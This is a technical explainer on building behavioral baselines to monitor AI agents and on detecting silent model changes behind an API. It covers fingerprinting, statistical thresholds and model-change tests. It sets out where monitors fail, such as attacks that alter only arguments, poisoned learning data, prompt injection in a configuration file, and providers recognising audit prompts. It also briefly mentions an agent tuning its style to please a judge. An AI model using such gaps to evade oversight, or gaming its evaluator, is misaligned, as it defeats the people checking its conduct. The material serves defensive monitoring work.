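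Monitoring live traffic is harder because sessions do not arrive as six standard tasks. The operator also usually wants to know whether a session fits the expected configuration at all, and the alternatives may be unknown. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding models that were missing from the references. The classifier then identified and accepted only 71% to 76% of samples from known models, and it wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of samples from unknown ones. Its success rates on the two groups averaged about 80%.

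Web agents show the same gap between known and unknown models. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models operate a browser through one harness. Each model answered two sets of questions using Wikipedia and did two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon, attempting each item once. A script on the pages recorded clicks, scrolls and keystrokes with their times. The average F1 score for identifying the model from these records was between 0.73 and 0.79 depending on the task, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing.

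Detection of unknown models was tested by leaving out one model at a time and measuring how often a trace from that model looked more unusual than a trace from a known model. Chance is 0.5. Most results were above 0.6, and the best was 0.84. But Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when the classifier had been trained on it, scored below 0.5 on three of the four tasks, which means its traces usually looked less unusual than those of the known models.

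The classifier relied mostly on timing, especially the length and variability of pauses. Random delays between actions sharply reduced its accuracy. Retraining on delayed traces recovered most of the lost accuracy by shifting weight to what the agents did. This is a reason to keep timing separate from actions in a baseline. A busy server can lengthen every pause without changing the agent's choices.

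A classifier trained on one Wikipedia task scored only 0.41 or 0.50 on the other, while training on both raised the score to 0.77 to 0.81. Habits seem to carry over to new examples of a familiar type of task much better than to a new type. This may explain why new tasks made almost no difference in Oderinwale's result. Those tasks were more bugs of the kind used to train the classifier, whereas Lugoloobi and colleagues tested theirs on a different set of questions.

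Behavioral profiles do not carry over to a new harness. In a test with six models, classifiers trained on one browser harness scored 0.10 to 0.21 on another, where chance is 0.17. A new prompt telling four shopping agents to follow a fixed procedure also lowered the score of a classifier trained on the old prompt, from 0.92 to 0.44. After retraining on the new prompt, the classifier scored 0.96. The agents were behaving as consistently as before, but in a way the old profile no longer described.

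Short traces contain little evidence of any of this. A classifier trained on full traces scored 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

### How much one configuration varies

Lugoloobi and colleagues ran each model once per question, so their data cannot show how much repeated runs would differ. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues ran six web agents 30 times each on one fixed task. Using mouse, keyboard and other interaction data, they told the agents apart from each other and from a group of human visitors without error. With request timing alone, accuracy was 85.7%.

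The agents all had different harnesses and, in most cases, different models, which makes perfect accuracy less impressive. Skyvern, for example, fills in forms without pressing keys, while the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents type each character. Kang and colleagues did not test later versions of any agent, but they expect accuracy to fall as agents change.

The repeated runs also show that an agent can be easy to identify even if it behaves inconsistently. Browser Use's keystrokes and mouse movements varied widely from run to run, and seven of the ChatGPT agent's 30 runs took about 700 seconds, much longer than the rest. The classifier still identified both agents every time.

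One way to measure such variation is to repeat each task several times, calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the action shares of every pair of runs, and subtract the average from one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines this score and another for the order of actions, which the divergence ignores. A run that reads, edits and tests has the same action shares as one that tests, edits and reads, so their divergence is 0. The order score counts the actions one must insert, delete or replace to turn one run into the other, then divides by the length of the longer run. Here two of three actions need replacing, a difference of 0.67.

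Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran each of four models ten times on each of 200 research questions and found 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs, depending on the model. On coding tasks, where all four models used the same harness, GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps per run and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 81.8. The standard deviation of the step count was 17.7% of the average for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. Even the steadiest of these models would fail the stability filter in Google's data-transfer rule, which requires less than 10%.

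Much of the variation between runs is in the arguments, the values an agent passes to its tools. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. Across runs of the same task, the similarity score was 0.87 for tool order but only 0.69 for arguments. For deliberately vague requests, the scores were 0.79 and 0.52. Ten runs per task may be too few to measure consistency precisely, since tool-order scores from separate halves of the runs correlated at only 0.66.

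Yagubyan regards the variation in arguments as harmless because it did not predict whether the agent completed the task correctly. Often the agent had merely phrased a search differently. For security it is a nuisance, because a manipulated agent may change nothing except an email's recipient, and that change has to stand out from all the harmless rewording. It helps to record the parts of an argument that should stay stable, such as the recipient's domain, separately from free text. (Arguments may also help to identify the model. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a method for inferring a hidden model from its tool arguments and the errors they cause.)

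### Recognisable does not mean predictable

A fingerprint is a tendency over many actions, and even a weak tendency can be enough to identify an agent. Suppose that after a failed test, agent A edits the code 60% of the time and agent B 40%, and that both otherwise search for more information. If a trace contains 101 failed tests, one can attribute it to A when edits outnumber searches and to B when they don't. This is right about 98% of the time if the choices are independent. But the best prediction of what A will do after any one failed test, that it will edit the code, is still wrong 40% of the time.

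Oderinwale's figures show the same pattern. A model trained to predict an agent's next action was right 46% to 61% of the time for the six Claude and GPT agents in SWE-agent, and 82% of the time for Agentless, which is scripted. The baseline in the table below is presumably the accuracy of always guessing the agent's most common action.

| Agent | Baseline | Next-action accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent | 13% | 46% |
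| GPT-4o in SWE-agent | 27% | 60% |
| Claude 4 in SWE-agent | 51% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 in Moatless | 65% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 in Agentless | 31% | 82% |

Claude 4 is one of the two easiest agents to identify, and the prediction model correctly predicts 61% of its actions, the best result among the open-ended agents. But most of that accuracy comes from Claude 4's frequent file reads, and the model improves on the baseline prediction by only ten points. If a monitor raised an alert whenever Claude 4 departed from the predicted action, an average session of 65 steps would produce about 25 alerts. Agentless, which averages 13 steps, would still produce two. For open-ended agents, it makes more sense to score whole sessions or look for actions that are very rare in the behavioral baseline than to treat every wrong prediction as an anomaly.

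Consistent behavior is also not necessarily good. In Mehta's experiment, on between 5.5% and 10% of questions, a model took at most two different paths in ten runs and still gave a wrong answer in most of them. Four of the six agents that Kang and colleagues tested skipped the last page of the task in all 30 runs. In a baseline built from those runs, skipping the page would count as normal.

An agent can do harm without its fingerprint changing. The measurements Wang and colleagues use leave out raw file paths, so a session that edits the wrong file could look exactly like one that edits the right file. A matching fingerprint is evidence about which configuration is running, but very weak evidence about what someone has persuaded the agent to do.

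### A split-half check

An operator can find out whether a particular invoice agent or support agent is consistent enough by comparing logs from the same configuration with each other. The operator cannot determine this from these experiments.

Take sessions with the same configuration hash and the same type of task, and divide them at random into two halves. Add up the actions of each type in each half, and calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the totals. Repeat this a few hundred times with new random splits to see how much the result varies. Then calculate the divergence between this configuration and another one on the same type of task, and between two types of task under the same configuration. The numbers for the invoice agent might look like this (they are invented):

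| Groups compared | What differs | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one configuration's sessions | Chance only | 0.01 on average, below 0.02 in 95% of splits |
| Two configurations, same type of task | The model | 0.14 |
| Two types of task, same configuration | The work | 0.31 |

Here the configuration's action shares are steady enough to use as a baseline, since the effect of changing the model stands out clearly from chance variation. But the type of task affects the shares even more than the model does, so a single baseline for all the agent's work would shift whenever the mix of tasks changed. The operator should keep a separate baseline for each type of task. If the halves had differed by 0.12 on average, a change of model would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and the operator would have needed more sessions, narrower task types or a different measure.

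All three comparisons should use groups of about the same size, because small samples differ by chance even when they come from the same source. If actions were independent, the expected divergence between two halves would be roughly

(k − 1) / (4n ln 2)

where k is the number of action types and n the number of actions in each half. With eight types and 100 actions per half, that is about 0.025. With 1,000 actions it is 0.0025. A detailed vocabulary needs much more data. With 192 types, the size Oderinwale settled on, 1,000 actions per half would still give about 0.07.

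Halves of real data differ by more than this because actions within a session are not independent. An agent that encounters a broken tool may retry it 30 times, and those retries are effectively one event. The random splits should therefore keep each session whole. *COGENT* handles a similar problem by resampling entire tasks and recalculating the pooled distributions each time. The same method can also estimate a margin of error for the differences between configurations.

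Each measure in the baseline needs its own check, because a configuration that passes on action shares may fail on other measures. Yagubyan's results suggest that an agent may call tools in a consistent order but with inconsistent arguments, and timing may fail the check because the provider's servers are busier on some days.

A random split also mixes old sessions with new ones, so it cannot reveal a change partway through the period. To detect one, the operator can split the same sessions by date. If the earlier and later halves differ by 0.08 while 95% of random splits differ by less than 0.02, something has changed, and the operator should not combine the sessions into one baseline until they know what.

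## Building a baseline from separate sessions

A configuration that behaves consistently still produces many short sessions rather than one long record. If those sessions behave alike, an operator can build a baseline by pooling them and treating each one as a single observation, so their length hardly matters. According to Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, many agents exist for a single operation, and these instances do not last long enough to establish a baseline. That is true if each instance needs its own baseline. An invoice session that makes six tool calls, for example, is too short for its average behavior to mean anything.

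Exabeam recommends giving agents formal user accounts where possible, so that existing UEBA models work on them unchanged. This also pools sessions, but by account rather than configuration.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) compared a baseline pooled from 24 earlier sessions with one learned inside a single session. The experiment joined short logged runs of an office agent into synthetic sessions for 12 users, each with a usual mix of tasks and pace of work. The detectors for both baselines measured how often the agent used each tool, how varied its arguments were and how it spaced its calls. In some test sessions, another person took over partway through. With thresholds that flagged 5% of harmless calls, the pooled-baseline detector flagged 24% of the other person's calls, and the single-session detector flagged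 12%.

The single-session baseline could not score anything before the 20th call, so it could not score the original runs, which were only three to five calls long. In sessions of about 20 calls, its performance was close to chance.

Pooling did not help with everything. When a user's work changed gradually, the pooled baseline caught 13% of the changed calls and the single-session baseline caught 15%. For calls caused by prompt injection, the figures were 7% and 11%, whereas checking each call against the session's own task caught 76%. More history does not help much if the attack has little effect on what is measured.

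### How fast the history builds up

If an agent has a chance p of using a tool in any one session, the chance that it never uses the tool in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is just under 5%. So if an agent has not used a tool in 300 sessions, we can be 95% confident that it uses the tool in fewer than about 1% of sessions. For n sessions with no use, the 95% limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

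An agent that runs 2,000 sessions a day reaches the 300-session limit in 3.6 hours, while a person who has one session a day takes 300 days.

That comparison slightly overstates the agent's advantage. At 2,000 sessions a day, a tool used in just under 1% of sessions would appear in almost 20 sessions every day, and each could raise a false alert. To be 95% confident that the tool will appear less than once a day on average, the operator needs 6,000 sessions without it, which takes three days. An agent with 200 sessions a day needs only 600 such sessions, which also takes three days. Higher volume lets the operator estimate a per-session rate sooner, but it does not shorten the time needed to establish a given limit on false alerts per day.

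The baseline also has to cover representative hours. Sessions from a Tuesday morning, however many there are, include no weekend jobs or month-end closing. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured the effect of such cycles in a simulated company network, where backup traffic at night was about 30 times its daytime level. All the false alerts from a volume baseline that ignored the time of day were on backups. The detection system using that baseline caught only 2 of 14 attacks that copied unusual amounts of data between sites, because the backups had made large transfers look normal. With a separate baseline for each hour, the same system caught 7.

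Repeated prompts are another problem. If a scheduler sends an agent the same prompt every five minutes, 300 sessions show one task 300 times. Sessions from the same batch of work also tend to resemble each other. A standard correction from survey sampling gives the effective number of observations as roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of sessions in each batch and ρ the correlation between them. Suppose 300 invoice sessions come from ten suppliers, 30 from each. If ρ is 0.2, they are worth about 44 independent sessions, and the limit on an unseen tool's use rate rises from 1% to about 7%. If all 30 sessions in each batch are identical, there are only ten observations and the limit is 26%.

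Operators should count days, batches and distinct prompts as well as sessions, and cover at least one full cycle of the work before trusting the baseline. For most office work that means a week, though the baseline won't yet cover month-end jobs.

### From sessions to an alert threshold

The operator begins with all the sessions that share a configuration hash and turns each into one row of a table. The columns record features such as the tools the session used, where it sent data and how many calls it made. As in the split-half check, each session stays whole.

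Next, the operator sorts the rows by type of task. Some types will have too few sessions. Canale's hourly baselines had the same problem. If the software had fewer than five observations of an account reading a certain table at a certain hour, it substituted data from the account's other hours, then from the account's other tables, and finally from other accounts that read the same table. For a rare type of invoice, the operator could likewise use sessions from the most similar common type.

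The baseline for each type can be simple. It needs the share of sessions that use each tool and destination, and the usual range of each quantity. Some quantities have to be judged together. A long session with many calls is ordinary, and so is a short session with few, but a long session with two calls may be odd even though neither number is. Shavit's detectors handle this with the Mahalanobis distance, which extends the z-score to several measurements:

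D = √((x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of measurements for a session (in Shavit's case, for the last 20 calls), μ contains their averages, and Σ records how the measurements vary together. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the result stable when there is little data.

The operator must set the alert threshold using sessions that were not used to fit the baseline. Every tool in the fitting sessions is already in the baseline, so a novelty score's false-positive rate on those sessions would appear to be zero. With 1,000 held-out sessions and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the operator sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The true rate then probably lies between 0.5% and 1.7%, or 10 to 34 false alerts a day if the agent runs 2,000 daily sessions. The range is wider if sessions are correlated.

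A baseline is best tested on later days and whole batches held out from training, rather than on sessions picked at random. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors to separate harmless agent sessions from attacked ones and measured them by AUROC, the chance that an attacked session scores higher than a harmless one (0.5 for random guessing). A detector using little more than tool names and sizes reached an AUROC of 0.90 when the training and test sessions shared tasks, but only 0.64 on new tasks. Much of what it had learned was which tools go with which task.

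### What to measure

The table below compares the main kinds of measurement. Most entries follow from how agents work, but there is experimental evidence relevant to several.

| Measurement | Depends mostly on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used | The job | Misuse of a familiar tool |
| Order of calls | The model and harness | The usual steps performed on the wrong data |
| Arguments and data touched | The job, though the wording depends on the model | Harmful values that resemble normal ones |
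| Destinations | The job | Theft through an approved destination |
| Volume | The job and the model | Small or slow theft |
| Duration and pauses | The model and the provider's servers | Anything done at normal speed |
| Errors and retries | The model, the harness and the state of the tools | Attacks that work the first time |

Zavrak's main dataset has 605 harmless sessions, in which eight models did 80 everyday tasks such as managing files or a calendar, and 3,797 attacked sessions. Detectors that used content (the meaning of arguments and tool responses) scored between 0.89 and 0.975 on new tasks, compared with 0.64 for detectors that used tool names and sizes. On a second dataset, where most sessions had only two or three calls, the best content-based score was 0.78.

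These detectors learned from labelled attacks, which a baseline does not have. Their scores therefore show what information the measurements contain, but not how well a baseline would use it. All the attacks in the main dataset targeted the same model, so the content-based detectors may have partly recognised that model's writing.

Even when content was included, changes to arguments alone were hard to detect. One detector found 87% of attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but 37% of those that altered only arguments. Replacing one file path with another barely changes the text, which is another reason to record the stable parts, such as the folder or customer, separately.

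Tool names and sizes did not show which model was running. When Zavrak used them to try to recognise the attacked model's harmless sessions, the score was 0.41, no better than guessing. In short tasks, the job largely determines the tools. The order and number of steps depend more on the model, as Oderinwale's coding agents showed. Claude 4 took nearly four times as many steps per task as Claude 3 Opus but cost about a third as much, $1.19 against $3.42. A change of model can therefore raise one measure of volume while lowering another.

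Wang and colleagues found that the habits most useful for identifying a model under two different harnesses included its choice of commands, how it inspected files and how it moved from editing to testing. *AgenTag* (2026) identifies coding agents from the changes they submit, and it also found text useful. Commit messages and descriptions worked nearly as well as all the data together, while the code itself worked worst.

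An operator watching the invoice agent for stolen credentials and manipulation should focus on destinations and data. Order, retries and wording are more useful for noticing changes in the agent's tendencies.

### Baselines and sequence models compared

Canale's simulation, based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, has 200 employees and 23 services but no AI agents. It still compares two common kinds of detector on the same events. One keeps a baseline for each person, device, service or job and flags new combinations and unusual volumes. The other, a sequence model, flags any event that is not among the ten most likely to follow the entity's previous two events. Both learned for 12 hours before being tested on 26 types of attack.

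| Detector | Attacks found | False positives a day | Attacks found within 10 false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for each entity | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Sequence model | 58% | 14,000 | 4% |
| Baselines and rules, weighted by rarity | 62% | 30 | 49% |

The sequence model detected more attacks involving people's accounts (81% against 57%), while the baselines detected more attacks inside running programs (67% against 41%). The sequence model does not record the time between events, so it cannot use regular timing to detect a program that contacts an outside server every 80 seconds. It still detected some of these programs because the order of their events was unusual.

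The third row combines the baselines with hand-written rules and gives less weight to signals that fire often. A signal with score s, from a rule that fires f times a day, has weight w = s / (1 + f/10). Each new signal about an entity raises its risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). For example, a signal with a score of 0.8, from a rule that fires ten times a day, has a weight of 0.4. One such signal would not raise the risk from 0 to the alert level of 0.7, but three arriving close together would raise it to 0.78.

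Canale describes the simulation's positive results as best cases because the simulation records every system and every link between identities. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the baselines found 37% of a test team's intrusions at 32,000 false positives a day. The sequence model found 18% at 30,000 false positives a day. Neither found any intrusions when limited to 100 false positives a day.

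For agents, a sequence model may do even worse, because the same agent can do the same task in several ways. Knowing which differences in order matter would help.

### How TraceAegis learns order and conditions

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a baseline from normal traces. Their system needs only a log of tool calls with their inputs, outputs and order, and has no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

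One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, calls a triage tool that recommends departments, and then gets checklists from orthopedics and psychiatry. It may contact the two departments in either order.

TraceAegis gives every tool a level, starting from the earliest position the tool takes in any normal trace. The keyword tool is on level 1 and the triage tool is on level 2. Orthopedics and psychiatry are both on level 3 because each comes third in some trace, and the algorithm treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. Whenever a tool moves to a different level, the algorithm adjusts all the other traces that contain it. It then cuts each trace into short units that follow the levels. Here, one unit goes from keywords to triage to orthopedics, and another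 goes from keywords to triage to psychiatry.

A language model writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopedics". It then merges the rules for units with the same tools, which might give "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopedics". TraceAegis first checks whether every unit in a new trace has occurred before, so a trace that contacts a department before triage fails. If every unit has occurred before, a language model checks whether the conditions fit the rules. A trace that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this check.

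Liu and colleagues tested this on the hospital agent and a purchasing agent. For each, they generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal traces contained sequences that do not occur in normal work, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as referring a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The best F1 scores were 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.936 for the purchasing agent. Language models that judged the traces without the learned rules scored at most 0.865 and 0.846.

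The levels contributed most. With one language model, removing them lowered the hospital score from 0.948 to 0.499, while removing the conditions lowered it only to 0.892. The choice of language model also mattered, since the smallest one tested reached 0.814 and 0.739 with the full system.

These scores look less impressive at high volume. The published precision and accuracy imply that the best versions flagged about 3% of normal traces for the hospital agent and 6% for the purchasing agent. At 2,000 sessions a day, those rates would produce roughly 65 to 120 false alerts daily.

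Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's five-stage agent for finding software vulnerabilities. In one attack, instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings on a running program. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this test.

All three agents follow largely fixed workflows, and the method depends on that. A coding agent might instead read a file, edit it, run a test and read again. Reading is on level 1 because it comes first, but it also comes last, so the published algorithm moves editing and testing up to level 1 too. Each unit then contains a single tool, and the order check only shows whether the agent has ever used that tool. For an agent like this, TraceAegis would have to rely almost entirely on its conditions.

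### The first days of a new agent

A new agent has no live sessions to pool, but the operator can run it on test tasks before deployment. One run per task is not enough. Kang and colleagues gave each web agent 30 runs, but by the rule of three, a behavior that never appears in 30 runs could still occur up to about 10% of the time, at 95% confidence.

More prompts are usually worth more than more repetitions. Suppose the operator can afford 300 runs, and runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Ten prompts with 30 runs each are worth about 19 independent sessions, while 100 prompts with three runs each are worth 150. A few prompts should still get many repetitions, to show how much the agent varies when the task stays the same. (Forrest and colleagues' test messages for sendmail followed the same approach.)

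Test runs also differ from real work. Kang and colleagues told their agents to use made-up data and to finish each page after one round of interaction. These instructions make agents easier to compare, but real users and suppliers send incomplete requests and unreadable files. Test runs are probably a fair guide to which tools and destinations a job needs, but a poor guide to how long it takes and what errors occur.

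Live sessions can gradually outweigh the test runs if the operator adds the counts together. If the invoice agent checked the supplier database in 12 of 30 test runs and 8 of its first 10 live sessions, the combined estimate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If the live rate stays at 80%, the estimate reaches 76% after 300 live sessions, and the test runs hardly matter. Until then, the baseline is weak evidence, so it makes sense to give the agent narrow permissions and have people review more of its work.

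### Misbehavior in the learning data

All these methods assume that the sessions used for learning are harmless. If they are not, pooling makes the damage worse, because every later session is compared with the same faulty baseline.

If a manipulated session sends even one file to an attacker's address during the learning period, a simple novelty score will no longer treat that address as new. Attacks during this period also distort averages. Suppose 990 of 1,000 sessions open about 5 files each, with a standard deviation of 2, and the other ten are attacks that open 500 each. The average rises to about 10 and the standard deviation to about 49. A later attack that opens 100 files then has a z-score of only 1.8, compared with 47.5 under a clean baseline. The median barely changes, so a baseline built on medians would still expose the attack.

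TraceAegis has a similar weakness. If one of the vulnerability agent's training traces had the report before the check, the algorithm would put both on the same level and treat them as interchangeable. The attack on the company's agent would then pass the order check. Adding more clean traces would not help, because by design new data never removes a relation TraceAegis has learned. The conditions are less exposed because the language model is instructed to keep only those that appear in most examples, but this may also make it drop rare, legitimate conditions.

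An operator can require a tool or destination to appear in, say, five sessions across two days and two principals before it counts as normal. With thousands of sessions, this requirement has little downside. An attacker who can reach many sessions will still get past it, so a person should also read the list of destinations before the baseline is used. That is practical for an agent because one list covers thousands of sessions, whereas a company with 5,000 employees would have 5,000 profiles to read.

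A baseline alone won't reveal misbehavior that has been the same in every session from the start, as with the web agents that always skipped the last page of their task. To notice it, someone has to compare the baseline with a description of what the task requires.

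## Detecting that the model behind an agent has changed

When a provider silently updates a model, the configuration hash stays the same, so the monitor keeps comparing new sessions with the old model's baseline. A large change in behavior may trigger alerts that look like manipulation, while a smaller change may go undetected and gradually turn the baseline into a mixture of both models' behavior.

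### How a model changes under the same name

The simplest cause of a change is that an existing model name now points to a new model. Together AI, which hosts models for other companies, automatically redirects requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It publishes a list of these redirects, and its policy is not to redirect requests when the new model behaves very differently. An operator who never reads the list will see the agent keep working under the old model name.

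A provider can also run the same model differently. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its calculations. New chips or serving software change the rounding. The provider may also reroute some requests to another model or group of servers, to save money or by mistake.

Rerouting affects agents more than chatbots because an agent calls the model many times in one session. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a substitute at random, a session with 20 model calls has an 88% chance of including at least one reply from the substitute, so the operator has few sessions that used only the intended model.

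Serving bugs affected some of Anthropic's models in 2025. According to its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), one bug degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 between August 5 and September 4, and a separate bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 between August 26 and September 5. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's later postmortem, which reported that the problem affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak and went undetected for weeks. Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades quality and that user reports helped it find the bugs.

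Changes to a provider's harness can also affect operators who use it. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts. From March 26, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour, which made the agent forgetful and led to odd tool choices. On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words.

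Anthropic had undone all three changes by April 20. Its model service was unaffected, so a test that queried the model directly would not have detected the problems. The company's own evaluations did not reproduce them at first. Each change affected different sessions on a different schedule, and together they looked like a vague, general decline.

### GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2026

The best-known early study is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found large changes on several tasks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these were openly different versions. The study therefore shows how much an update can change, but it did not uncover a secret update. As a control, which many later studies lack, the researchers asked the same version the same questions again, and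 its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). A difference between versions means little unless it is clearly larger than these rates.

A more recent case looks like a silent update. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used GPT-4o to judge an agent that kept adjusting its answering style to suit the judge. Liu measured how strongly practice on text tasks affected what the agent later learned on visual tasks. A score of 0 means no effect, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong. In May 2026, eight runs averaged 1.18. In June, the same procedure with the same named version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gave exactly 0 in all eight runs.

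Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, and when Liu repeated the experiment through a different reseller on June 27, the effect was back, at 0.99. The change may therefore have been at the first reseller instead of at OpenAI, although Liu writes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation.

The exact zeros are also suspicious. The agent picks its styles partly at random, so separate runs should differ at least slightly even if style no longer affects the judge. Exact zeros would be expected if the agent had learned nothing because the judge's replies had stopped arriving or the program could no longer read them. Liu discards another GPT-4o result, with zeros for both preference and accuracy, as a data artifact. Something had certainly changed for anyone using the first reseller, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI changed the model.

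Kaplan describes another case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between the two tests. In all of these studies, researchers saw behavior change and then had to work out why. Operators can also test the served model directly, and the best test depends on what the provider lets them see.

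### If the provider returns probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Some services also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens. These log probabilities are more sensitive to model changes than the chosen token is, because a slight change to the model can shift all of them without changing which token is most likely.

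The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output with its log probabilities. The values vary a little even if nothing has changed, since a server handles several users' requests together and successive requests may reach different chips. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several samples from an earlier period and several from a later one. The test statistic is

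S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where m is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i. Suppose there are two tokens, and their averages move from −0.10 to −0.16 and from −2.50 to −2.10. Then S = (0.06 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.23.

The software tests whether 0.23 is large by comparing it with the values of S from many random splits of the pooled samples, much as in the split-half check.

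Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. It distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.915. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training) on one example, but it less reliably detected LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and alters the model far less. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly giving the model 100 algebra questions, which had an AUROC of 0.878.

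They also checked 189 live endpoints (models offered under a particular name by a particular provider) every hour over more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of them. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the version in Liu's experiment. They followed that version from June to December 2025 and, over the same months, found a change in GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure, so the provider matters as well as the model's name.

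No provider confirmed any of the changes. The researchers report contacting four providers. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details. The alarm was deliberately set to trigger only when S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so the true number of changes could be higher.

This method requires log probabilities, so many operators cannot use it. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. The method also cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of the chip it runs on.

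### If the provider returns only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* works without token probabilities by finding prompts, called border inputs, for which the model's two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied. When the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, a model should always pick its most probable token. On a border input, tiny variations in rounding are enough to change which token that is, so the same prompt sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

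The software finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It samples each of these 50 times as a reference. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each. One prompt would be too few, because an unchanged model that is evenly split between two tokens gives the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

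In tests on altered models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The next-best method that needs only text scored 0.61 at that price. Chauvin and colleagues then followed 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of them was Together AI's Mistral redirect, which the company's changelog dates to January 29. The changelog is a public record that the model changed, so this detection is better evidence than the earlier live study could offer.

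Searches using plain queries, or queries with reasoning switched off, found no border inputs for about a quarter of the endpoints. The method also fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then hidden too.

Both methods send unusual prompts, such as a lone letter. A dishonest provider could recognise these and answer them with the original model.

### If the operator has a trusted copy

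With an open-weight model, the operator can run a genuine copy and compare its replies with the provider's. This shows whether the endpoint is serving the advertised model, even if it has served a different one from the start. The methods above would miss that case because they only test whether the endpoint has changed over time.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt once to the provider and 100 times to the local copy. The local copy then scores every reply by how far down its own list of likely tokens each token was. If the provider's reply scores higher than 73 of the 100 local replies, its rank is 0.73. When both models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest and measures how far they are from even spacing:

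ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest rank. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, which makes the audit hard for a provider to recognise.

Zhu and colleagues measured the share of audits that detected a substitute, averaged over the fraction of requests substituted, from none to all. For three models quantized to 4 bits per weight, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64. For two of the three 8-bit versions it was 0.05, which is the test's target false-alarm rate, so the test was useless for those two. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

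The test also flagged Llama 3.2 3B as served by two live providers, in 96% and 99% of trials. Both served versions therefore behaved differently from the local copy, but the providers may have been running the genuine model with different settings.

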